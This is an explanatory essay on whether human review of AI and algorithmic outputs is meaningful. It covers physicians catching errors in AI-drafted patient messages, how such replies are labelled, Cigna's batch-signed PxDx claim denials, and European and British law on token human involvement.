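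That conclusion depends on how typical the texts were. With three topics and two kinds of author, AI's whole advantage comes from a handful of replies. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed, while the physicians had written theirs as they usually answer patients. A physician with more time might have matched them. Physicians had also checked the AI's replies for accuracy and made minimal changes, so the most accurate label would have named both contributors, but participants never saw that label in the main experiment.

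The evidence for the label's effect is stronger, because it comes from comparing identical texts, but the effect is small. Among people told that AI had written the reply, 78 percent were satisfied, compared with 82 percent of those told that the clinician had. It made no clear difference whether the topic was a refill or a possible cancer, although Cavalier and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect one.

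Replies with no disclosure did about as well as those that named the clinician. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients assume a human wrote the reply unless told otherwise, as customers apparently assume that humans make companies' decisions.

Higher satisfaction doesn't mean the medical content is better. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which lay people's satisfaction with replies didn't always match clinicians' ratings of the information in them. Patients usually can't tell whether a reply recommends the wrong dose, even though they can tell whether it is kind and thorough.

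### "Written by Dr. T."

In a follow-up survey, 893 of the Duke participants ranked five ways of disclosing the AI. The wording that most people put first was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." It was also the shortest, and Cavalier and colleagues wrote that Duke was adopting it.

This wording was the first choice of 33 percent of respondents, compared with the 20 percent expected if all five versions had been equally popular. It was a clear favourite, but two thirds preferred something else. The ranking also doesn't show that the wording makes patients more satisfied, because nobody rated a reply that included it, and crediting a doctor as well as AI did not raise ratings in the experiments by Reis and colleagues.

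In the main experiment, giving the clinician all the credit raised satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with giving it all to AI. A label that credits both would probably raise it by less.

The wording also changes how the human's role is described. "Written by Dr. T." presents the doctor as an expert who had help from an algorithm, while San Diego's notice presents the algorithm as the writer and the human as its reviewer. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports a notice like San Diego's at nine clinics in Colorado: "Automatically generated and then edited by", followed by a name.

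Dr. T. might decide what to tell the patient, write the message and borrow one friendly sentence from the draft, in which case Duke's wording is fair. But the software also allows Dr. T. to send the draft unchanged after finding nothing obviously wrong with it. Both "written by Dr. T." and "edited by" would then be false.

### Errors that physicians sent to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation to see whether physicians correct the mistakes in AI drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises the design. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft, and edited the drafts before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

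- a mistyped medicine name
- out-of-date advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, a physician missed about two thirds of them, and only one corrected all four. Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians sent each faulty draft without changing a word.

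Physicians can edit a draft without catching its errors. At least 65 percent of the physicians missed each error, and at most 45 percent sent the draft unedited, so at least 20 percent, or four out of 20, changed something in the faulty draft but left the error in place. A hospital that treated edits as evidence of review would have counted those drafts as reviewed.

The simulation had only 20 physicians and four errors, so the average is imprecise, and the true share of missed errors could easily be a half or four fifths. All the physicians worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show how many would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis when replying unaided. Physicians may also be more careful with real patients, whom they often know, or less careful at the end of a long day.

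Afterwards, 90 percent of the physicians said they trusted the AI, and 75 percent thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that this trust may have contributed to the missed errors. Most of the drafts were fine, and people pay less attention to a machine that is usually right. If so, a more reliable AI will make fewer errors, but reviewers will catch a smaller share of them.

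An experiment on mammograms supports the idea that reviewers follow a machine they have learned to trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

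| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. An experienced doctor's name on a message is therefore only somewhat reassuring.

Automation bias can also take a milder form, in which the doctor notices a difference but leaves the draft unchanged. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine eye doctors in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another could edit an AI draft directly, and a third could tell the AI what to change. The doctors editing directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6 percent).

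The doctors did catch some serious mistakes. One corrected a draft's false statement that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye during the operation. One doctor would have advised waiting two weeks before washing one's hair in the bath, but he left in the draft's advice to wait one week because the draft was "not completely wrong". Another worried that the drafts were changing how doctors think.

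The doctors' colleagues, who didn't know how each answer was written, rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and safer than those written from scratch. They gave 14 of the answers from scratch a rating that indicated harm, compared with seven of the directly edited ones. Doctors in a hurry write short answers and leave things out. The experiment shows that doctors can write better answers with a draft than without one, but it had no group of unedited drafts, so it doesn't show whether the doctors improved them.

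### How often clinicians edit in practice

In practice, most clinicians ignore most drafts. English and colleagues report that staff at the Colorado clinics used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts, or 12 percent. At a large New York health system, 75 professionals started from the draft 19.4 percent of the time, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). In Groningen, however, clinicians started from the draft in 58 percent of 919 replies. These rates aren't directly comparable, partly because some hospitals generate drafts for messages that nobody answers. In New York, 80 percent of messages received no reply.

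Clinicians may reject drafts for reasons unrelated to accuracy, so a low rate of use does not necessarily show that they are selective. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that the New York staff favoured drafts that were shorter, easier to read and more informative. A clinician who always starts from a blank page may not have read the draft.

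The drafts that clinicians do use matter more for the patient who sees a label. Of the 529 Groningen replies that started from a draft, 302 kept less than a tenth of it by one measure of shared wording. The other 227 stayed much closer to the draft, typically keeping 86 percent of its words by a second measure. But the second measure gives a typical overlap of 58 percent even for the 302 heavily edited replies, so the two measures don't agree well. Hu and colleagues describe another site where clinicians used 17.5 percent of drafts, but only 2.6 percent with little or no editing. If both figures are shares of all drafts, clinicians sent about one in seven of the drafts they used more or less as the AI wrote them.

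That is much less than the 35 to 45 percent in the simulation by Biro and colleagues. The comparison is rough because clinicians at work can discard a draft they dislike, but it suggests that doctors in real clinics edit drafts more than the simulation implies. Only five of the 43 physicians and other senior clinicians surveyed in Colorado agreed that drafts rarely needed significant edits. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that nearly all drafts in real pilots needed editing.

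None of these records shows whether the edits removed errors. Measures of shared wording count every word equally, so replacing a formal greeting with a warm one may count as a larger edit than correcting "one week" to "two weeks."

Reviewing also uses up most of the time that a draft saves. In Groningen, clinicians who kept a good part of the draft typically spent 74 seconds writing the reply, compared with 88 when they started from a blank page. But they spent 53 seconds before starting to write, compared with 34. Overall, a typical reply took 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. According to TechTarget, the New York researchers found a larger saving, with a typical time of 331 seconds instead of 355, but also estimated that reading the draft and the patient's message takes more than twice as long as reading the message alone. A clinician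 under pressure can save that time by reading the draft less carefully.

### How much clinicians would need to edit

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much clinicians would have to edit AI drafts to match what they would have written themselves. The researchers, most of them at Dartmouth College, collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians at a rural health system. They used nearly all of these to train models and tested drafts on much smaller sets.

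In this study, a language model trained for the task compared each draft with a clinician's own reply to the same message. No clinician edited the drafts. The model checked whether each sentence of the clinician's reply appeared in the draft. Anything missing counted as an addition the clinician would have to make, and anything extra counted as a deletion. The researchers combined the two into one score, which they interpret as the share of editing work the draft would save.

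The best drafts came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, when the researchers told it what kinds of content a good reply contains. These drafts included 43 percent of what the clinicians had written, but only 20 percent of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. A score combining both measures was 26 percent, so most of the work would remain. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that drafts would substantially benefit doctors only if they had to edit less than 30 percent of the text.

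But the score doesn't measure how many drafts were wrong. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it saved only 24 percent of the editing. Two competent doctors often write quite different replies, and a stronger model wouldn't remove that difference unless it learned each doctor's habits. The estimate also depends on doctors restoring their own version every time, which they don't always do, as the example of the eye doctor who let the advice about washing pass shows.

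The study is more informative about what the drafts left out. The next table compares clinicians' replies with drafts from three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, before any adaptation:

| Reply contains | Clinicians | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| A question about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| A question about medicines | 30% | 5% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

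Clinicians often asked for more information where the AI gave an answer. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft suggested that the drug might require a change of diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

A missing question is harder to notice than a false statement. The advice about diet is reasonable in itself, so a doctor who reviews the draft line by line may find nothing to correct. To notice the missing question, the doctor has to think about the patient before accepting the AI's account of the problem. The independent first judgment in Berger and colleagues' confirmation tree guarantees this. Special training reduced the gap, raising the share of drafts with a question about symptoms to 29 percent.

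### The arithmetic of review

Whether review makes messages safer depends on the errors that clinicians remove and on any they add. Four quantities determine the result:

- e is the share of drafts that contain an error.
- r is the share of drafts that a clinician reviews.
- d is the share of errors in reviewed drafts that the clinician catches and corrects.
- f is the share of correct drafts that the clinician spoils while reviewing them.

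The share of messages that reach patients with an error is then

final error rate = e(1 − rd) + (1 − e)rf

The first term covers the AI's errors that survive, and the second covers new errors by the clinician.

Suppose that 10 percent of drafts contain an error and that clinicians review all of them. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study missed about two thirds of the errors, so d is about one third. Suppose also that clinicians introduce an error into 2 percent of the correct drafts, perhaps by deleting a warning to shorten the message. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 are wrong and 900 are right. The clinicians correct 33 of the wrong drafts and introduce errors into 18 of the right ones, which leaves 67 + 18 = 85 messages with an error. Review has therefore lowered the error rate from 10 percent to about 8.5 percent.

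If doctors instead introduce errors into 5 percent of the correct drafts, they add 45 wrong messages, for a total of 67 + 45 = 112. The error rate rises to about 11.2 percent, so patients would have been slightly safer if the doctors had sent the drafts unchanged.

The values of e and f are invented, and only d comes from an experiment. The true value of e depends heavily on what counts as an error. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), an automated checker flagged 350 of 1,570 real drafts at Stanford, or 22 percent. A physician who reviewed 100 of the drafts found errors in 57, but the researchers had deliberately included many that the checker had flagged. Many of these errors were probably not dangerous. Hu and colleagues' review includes a simulation with messages from imaginary cancer patients, in which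 about 7 percent of drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

Much less is known about f. Clinicians who know the patient may almost never spoil a correct draft, but the students in Sele and Chugunova's experiment changed good predictions at least as often as bad ones.

Review helps only if clinicians remove more errors than they add, that is, if ed > (1 − e)f. With e at 10 percent and d at one third, review stops helping when clinicians spoil more than about 3.7 percent of correct drafts. A better AI lowers that limit because it leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct drafts to spoil. If only 5 percent of drafts contain an error, the limit is about 1.8 percent. It would be lower still if doctors also became less attentive, as Biro and colleagues fear.

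The formula also shows why it is hard to tell reviewers who don't read the drafts from those who read them and miss the errors. The share of the AI's own errors that physicians correct depends only on the product of r and d. Physicians would correct a third of these errors if they all read the drafts and each caught a third, or if only half of them read the drafts and those caught two thirds. The hospital needs a different remedy in each case. Doctors who don't read the drafts may need more time or fewer messages, while those who read them and miss the errors may need better information, or a system that makes them answer the question before they see the draft.

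Counting errors gives a mistyped medicine name the same weight as an overlooked case of ketoacidosis, so a review that caught only the most dangerous mistakes could be well worth having even if the total number of errors rose. The formula also leaves out how often doctors make errors without AI. If a doctor working alone would have made an error in 12 percent of replies, patients would be better off with an AI draft and a poor review, at 11.2 percent. The experiment with eye doctors suggests that this is possible.

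Hospitals may already have the records needed to replace the invented numbers. Chen and colleagues collected 146,681 patient messages from three months at Stanford, each with the AI's draft and the clinician's final reply. Physicians could take the cases where the clinician started from the draft, mark the errors in both the draft and the final reply, and estimate how many errors the clinician's review removed and how many it added.

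## Insurance denials signed by doctors and the legal test of meaningful review

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, reportedly refused hundreds of thousands of claims without opening the patients' files. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported this in March 2023 in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a joint investigation with The Capitol Forum.

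The insurer's refusals to pay were coverage decisions rather than advice, so patients couldn't ignore them the way a shop owner can ignore a recommendation to order 140 coats. The case still matters for hybrid attribution because doctors signed the refusals, and patients had to trust that those doctors had considered their claims.

### How doctors signed denials in batches

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and in 2021 his doctor ordered a blood test for vitamin D deficiency. Cigna sent a letter refusing to pay the $350 bill on the grounds that the test was not "medically necessary". A medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims, had signed the letter.

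The system behind the letter is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It works like this:

1. After the treatment, the patient's doctor sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
2. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of conditions that justify the procedure.
3. If it is, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If it isn't, the software sends the claim to a medical director, in a batch with others.
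5. The medical director signs the denials electronically.

Cigna and its critics disagree mainly about the last step. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 denials took ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, said that it "is not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report*, Cigna says that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

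Internal Cigna records seen by ProPublica show that the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Those months had 41 weekdays, so a doctor who did nothing else for eight hours each weekday would have had just under ten seconds per claim. Cigna disputes the 1.2-second average, but this calculation doesn't use it. The calculation does assume that the spreadsheet counted denials, as former Cigna doctors said. Cigna didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

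Reviewing each claim thoroughly would probably have cost Cigna more than denying it saved. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse screens the claim and a medical director reviews it, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial.

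### Cigna's account

Cigna says it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after patients have already had them, and that it pays 94 percent of these claims automatically. Physicians can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, or appeal. If the same percentage held in 2022, the 300,000 denials would be the remaining 6 percent of about five million claims. But medical directors play no part in the automatic payments, so the 94 percent figure is not evidence of how carefully they consider the other claims.

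PxDx is an algorithm in the broad sense used in research on algorithmic advice. Cigna (2023), however, described it in a press release as software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and Cigna (2025) repeated in its answer to a lawsuit that it is not an algorithm. A doctor can neglect to check the results of a simple matching table as easily as those of a large AI model.

Cigna described the doctors' work more fully in *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case. Cigna said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could approve the denial if they agreed. It also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another.

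Even if this is right, the doctors, like the Zurich students, had little information that the software lacked. A doctor who looks at two codes can confirm that they don't match, but can't learn from them that the patient needed the test. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer then examined his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

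Cigna also compares PxDx to the way Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, refuses claims with the wrong codes. ProPublica notes that Medicare's system doesn't refuse payment on medical grounds. A clerk or a computer can reject a wrongly coded bill, but many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer can refuse it for medical reasons, such as a blood test being unnecessary.

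Cigna says that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, but pressure to work quickly could create one if denying a claim takes less time than investigating it. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (2024), Rucker and Armstrong report that Debby Day, a medical director, found mistakes in files that nurses had prepared. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the file, which avoided an almost certain denial. She said that her bosses didn't want to hear about such mistakes and warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. Her example involves files prepared by nurses, not PxDx, but it shows how an employer can discourage careful review without forbidding it.

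### The lawsuit in California

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans said a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and they argued that PxDx had decided instead. Cigna replied that its doctors had made the decisions, using PxDx.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge found that Cigna was reading the plans as if an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plans' plain language. California law also allows only a competent, licensed health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The judge wrote that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm.

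The judge interpreted what review means but did not decide what Cigna's doctors had done. She was deciding only whether the case could continue, and at that stage courts generally assume that a plaintiff's allegations are true. Parts of the ruling favoured Cigna. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified terms in their plans that entitled them to the money. Cigna also produced evidence that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six patients, including Kisting-Leung, and those three had no evidence to the contrary.

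One of the other three left the case in August 2026, according to *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two named plaintiffs remain. They hope to represent everyone whose claims Cigna refused through PxDx. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked the judge to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to request this. When they filed it, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut. As of the August filings, neither side had had to prove how the doctors worked.

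Since January 2025, California law has barred health insurers from letting artificial intelligence, an algorithm or any other software tool refuse care as medically unnecessary. Because the ban covers any software tool, an insurer couldn't avoid it by arguing that its software isn't an algorithm.

### How European and British law treat a token reviewer

Meaningful review is review by a competent person who examines the case and has the time, information and authority to change the result. A related protection in European law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can automate such a decision if, for example, the person explicitly consents or a contract makes it necessary. In those cases the person can demand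 human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

An employee's click isn't enough to take a decision outside Article 22, which covers "solely" automated decisions. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators finalised in 2018 and that still apply, a company can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office adds in its AI guidance that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

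These rules don't govern Cigna's American business, but they help identify what its reviews lacked. Its medical directors were qualified doctors and, according to Cigna, could decline to approve a denial. But ProPublica reported that they had not seen the patient's record, so they could not have considered all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 to some cases in which a human at another organisation takes the final step. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A person refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the data behind their score, but SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and gave only a general explanation. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly"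 on it. Otherwise the applicant might not be able to get an explanation from either company, because the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it as an automated decision.

The court didn't say how strong the influence has to be. A high rate of agreement with the score isn't enough to establish that influence. Comparing decisions made with and without the score would provide better evidence. In the Wisconsin bail experiment, seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by only 5.5 percentage points, which suggests the judge did not rely on it heavily. If agreement had risen to 99 percent, it would be hard to call the judge's involvement independent.

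The ruling remains binding across the EU. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making it easier for companies to automate decisions that a contract requires. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so courts would still have to decide when a human's involvement means that a decision is not solely automated.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the test into statute. Under rules in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't qualify.

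The Act also changes the consequences of failing the test. British companies may now automate most significant decisions if they inform people and allow them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A lender therefore has less reason to pretend that a human reviews every application. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data, so a health insurer could still be tempted to rely on a nominal reviewer.

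### The Uber drivers

A Dutch court has applied Article 22 to Uber, which said humans had reviewed its decisions. Uber had accused several drivers of fraud and deactivated their accounts. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, notes that there was no personal contact with the drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber told them the decision was final.

A lower court had accepted Uber's claim that humans were involved, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it. The appeal court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers. It therefore looked at what the reviewers did, not just at whether Uber employed any. But the two courts disagreed about the same reviews, so companies can't always predict whether a court will find their reviews meaningful.

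The appeal court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions. The drivers did not get that information immediately after winning. In *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the drivers' union ADCU reports that a court later found that Uber had not explained its decisions to dismiss two drivers, and set further penalties of €4,000 a day.

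Other drivers had obtained a quicker remedy two years earlier. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes an order to restore their accounts within a week. But the court gave that judgment by default, without hearing Uber's defence, so it didn't test any claim of human review.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required meaningful human involvement.

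He argues that people can't do what the policies ask of them. They both follow and overrule algorithms when they shouldn't, and neither explanations nor training has reliably solved the problem. He also argues that the policies still make it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm. An agency that might otherwise have to show that its algorithm is accurate and fair can say instead that an official will catch the mistakes. If the official misses one, the agency and the software's supplier can blame the official.

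Physicians' failure to catch errors in AI-drafted messages and the Zurich students' unhelpful adjustments both support the first part. The second part is harder to test because nobody can observe which algorithms governments would have rejected without a promise of human oversight.

Green wrote about governments, but the Cigna case illustrates his concern. A former official who helped conceive the system told ProPublica that colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", and that the company's lawyers approved it. State laws required a doctor to review denials made on medical grounds. If the former employees are right, Cigna met that requirement with a doctor's signature, which allowed it to deny claims it had previously paid.

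Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine and approve the plan before the agency went ahead.

### Whether review can work

One reply to Green is that people's failures depend partly on how their work is organised. Berger and colleagues' confirmation tree, for example, improved on ordinary AI advice by hiding the AI's answer from the people judging each case. An insurer could similarly give a doctor the patient's record without revealing that the software had flagged the claim.

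Organisations can also test their reviewers. Airports do this by inserting images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. An insurer could mix into the flagged claims some that independent doctors had judged valid, and count how many of those its medical directors approved. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds would approve almost none of them. If the directors approved 70 of 100, their true approval rate for such claims would probably lie between about 60 and 80 percent.

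Green also wants evidence that oversight works, so this reply contradicts him less than it may seem to. The remaining disagreement is largely about cost. Good review may be possible, but if it costs a few hundred dollars per claim and the average refusal saves $135, an insurer won't pay for it voluntarily. The insurer could instead use the software only to approve claims, pay the doubtful ones without review, or reserve its doctors for expensive treatments. An organisation that can't afford a review that can find mistakes shouldn't rely on that review to make its algorithm safe.

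Oversight rules also give people grounds to challenge token review. The California judge let the patients' case continue because their plans and state law required a doctor's decision. If neither had mentioned doctors, Cigna could have admitted that software made the decisions, and the patients would have had no such claim. The Uber drivers won because Article 22 requires more than symbolic human involvement. A rule can therefore encourage token review and still help people expose it, though that may take years.

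### What a named human offers besides accuracy

A human reviewer may be worth having even if the review doesn't improve accuracy. Unlike an algorithm, a doctor can appear before a regulator or lose a medical licence. A name on a letter also gives the patient someone to question. Van Terheyden suspected from the vague wording of his letter that the doctor who signed it had not taken much care.

His experience is also a reason to distinguish the signature from the right of appeal. He got his bill paid because the outside reviewer read the record seven months after the test, not because a doctor had signed the denial. A company could offer the same appeal without a doctor's name on the original letter, as the UK's new rules allow for many automated decisions.

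Appeals help only the people who make them. Cigna estimated that 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of the 300,000 denials were mistaken, and that people with mistaken denials appealed at the same rate as everyone else. They would appeal 1,500 of the 30,000 mistaken denials, and the other 28,500 would stand. People with a good case may well appeal more often, but many will pay a small bill to avoid the trouble.

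For the same reason, a high success rate on appeal doesn't show how many of the other denials were wrong. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported that the chair of a congressional committee had written to Cigna about the high rate of successful appeals against PxDx decisions. That rate is a good reason to investigate, but the people who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't. An insurer could find out how many of the unchallenged denials were wrong by having independent doctors examine a random sample of them.

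Naming a human can also direct blame at the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A medical director who has to clear thousands of claims a day shares responsibility for the result with the managers who set the workload. Naming a person provides real accountability only if that person had enough control to act differently and the organisation answers for the conditions they worked in.

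### What a truthful label leads people to believe

"Reviewed by a doctor" could describe an hour with a patient's records or a fifth of a second on one claim in a batch of 50. A reader will probably assume that someone competent looked at the case, could have changed the result, would have noticed a serious error and is accountable for the decision. The assurance that raised trust among Aoki's respondents in Japan didn't specify any of this.

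Even a highly qualified reviewer may lack the competence that people assume. A heart specialist, for example, may not be suited to approve a decision about a child's epilepsy. The label also leaves out what the doctor looked at. "A doctor compared your billing codes with our policy and did not open your medical record" would be much more informative, but few insurers would want to print it. Naming the software isn't enough either. Randall Rentsch, one of the two remaining plaintiffs against Cigna, received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but says he learned that Cigna was using the algorithm only when he read about it in 2023.

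A statement that "a doctor makes the final decision" doesn't show how easily the doctor can disagree with the software. The doctor may have to write a justification each time they overrule it, while agreeing takes one click. Day corrected files she received, but she says the time it took put her job at risk. To judge whether reviewers have real authority, a customer would need to know how often they change the result and what happens to them when they do.

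People may also overestimate how much protection a second check provides. Suppose an algorithm and a doctor working alone would each be wrong in 10 percent of cases. A patient might multiply the two rates and expect both to be wrong in only 1 percent of cases, but that would require the doctor to catch nine out of ten of the algorithm's errors. If the doctor catches only a third, as the physicians did in the patient-message experiment, 6.7 percent of decisions will still be wrong, even if the doctor introduces no new errors. The decisions could accurately be described as "checked by a doctor" in either case. Neither the EU guidelines nor the UK Act sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers have to catch, so a review could satisfy the law and still miss most mistakes.

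A signature suggests that the person who signed will answer for the decision, but it leaves unclear to whom, or how. The patients in California are suing two Cigna companies, not the doctors who signed the letters. That may be fair, since the companies designed the process and have the money to compensate people. But a patient who wants an explanation needs a reviewer who remembers the case or at least recorded a reason for agreeing with the software, and a doctor who signed 121,000 denials in two months is unlikely to have done either.
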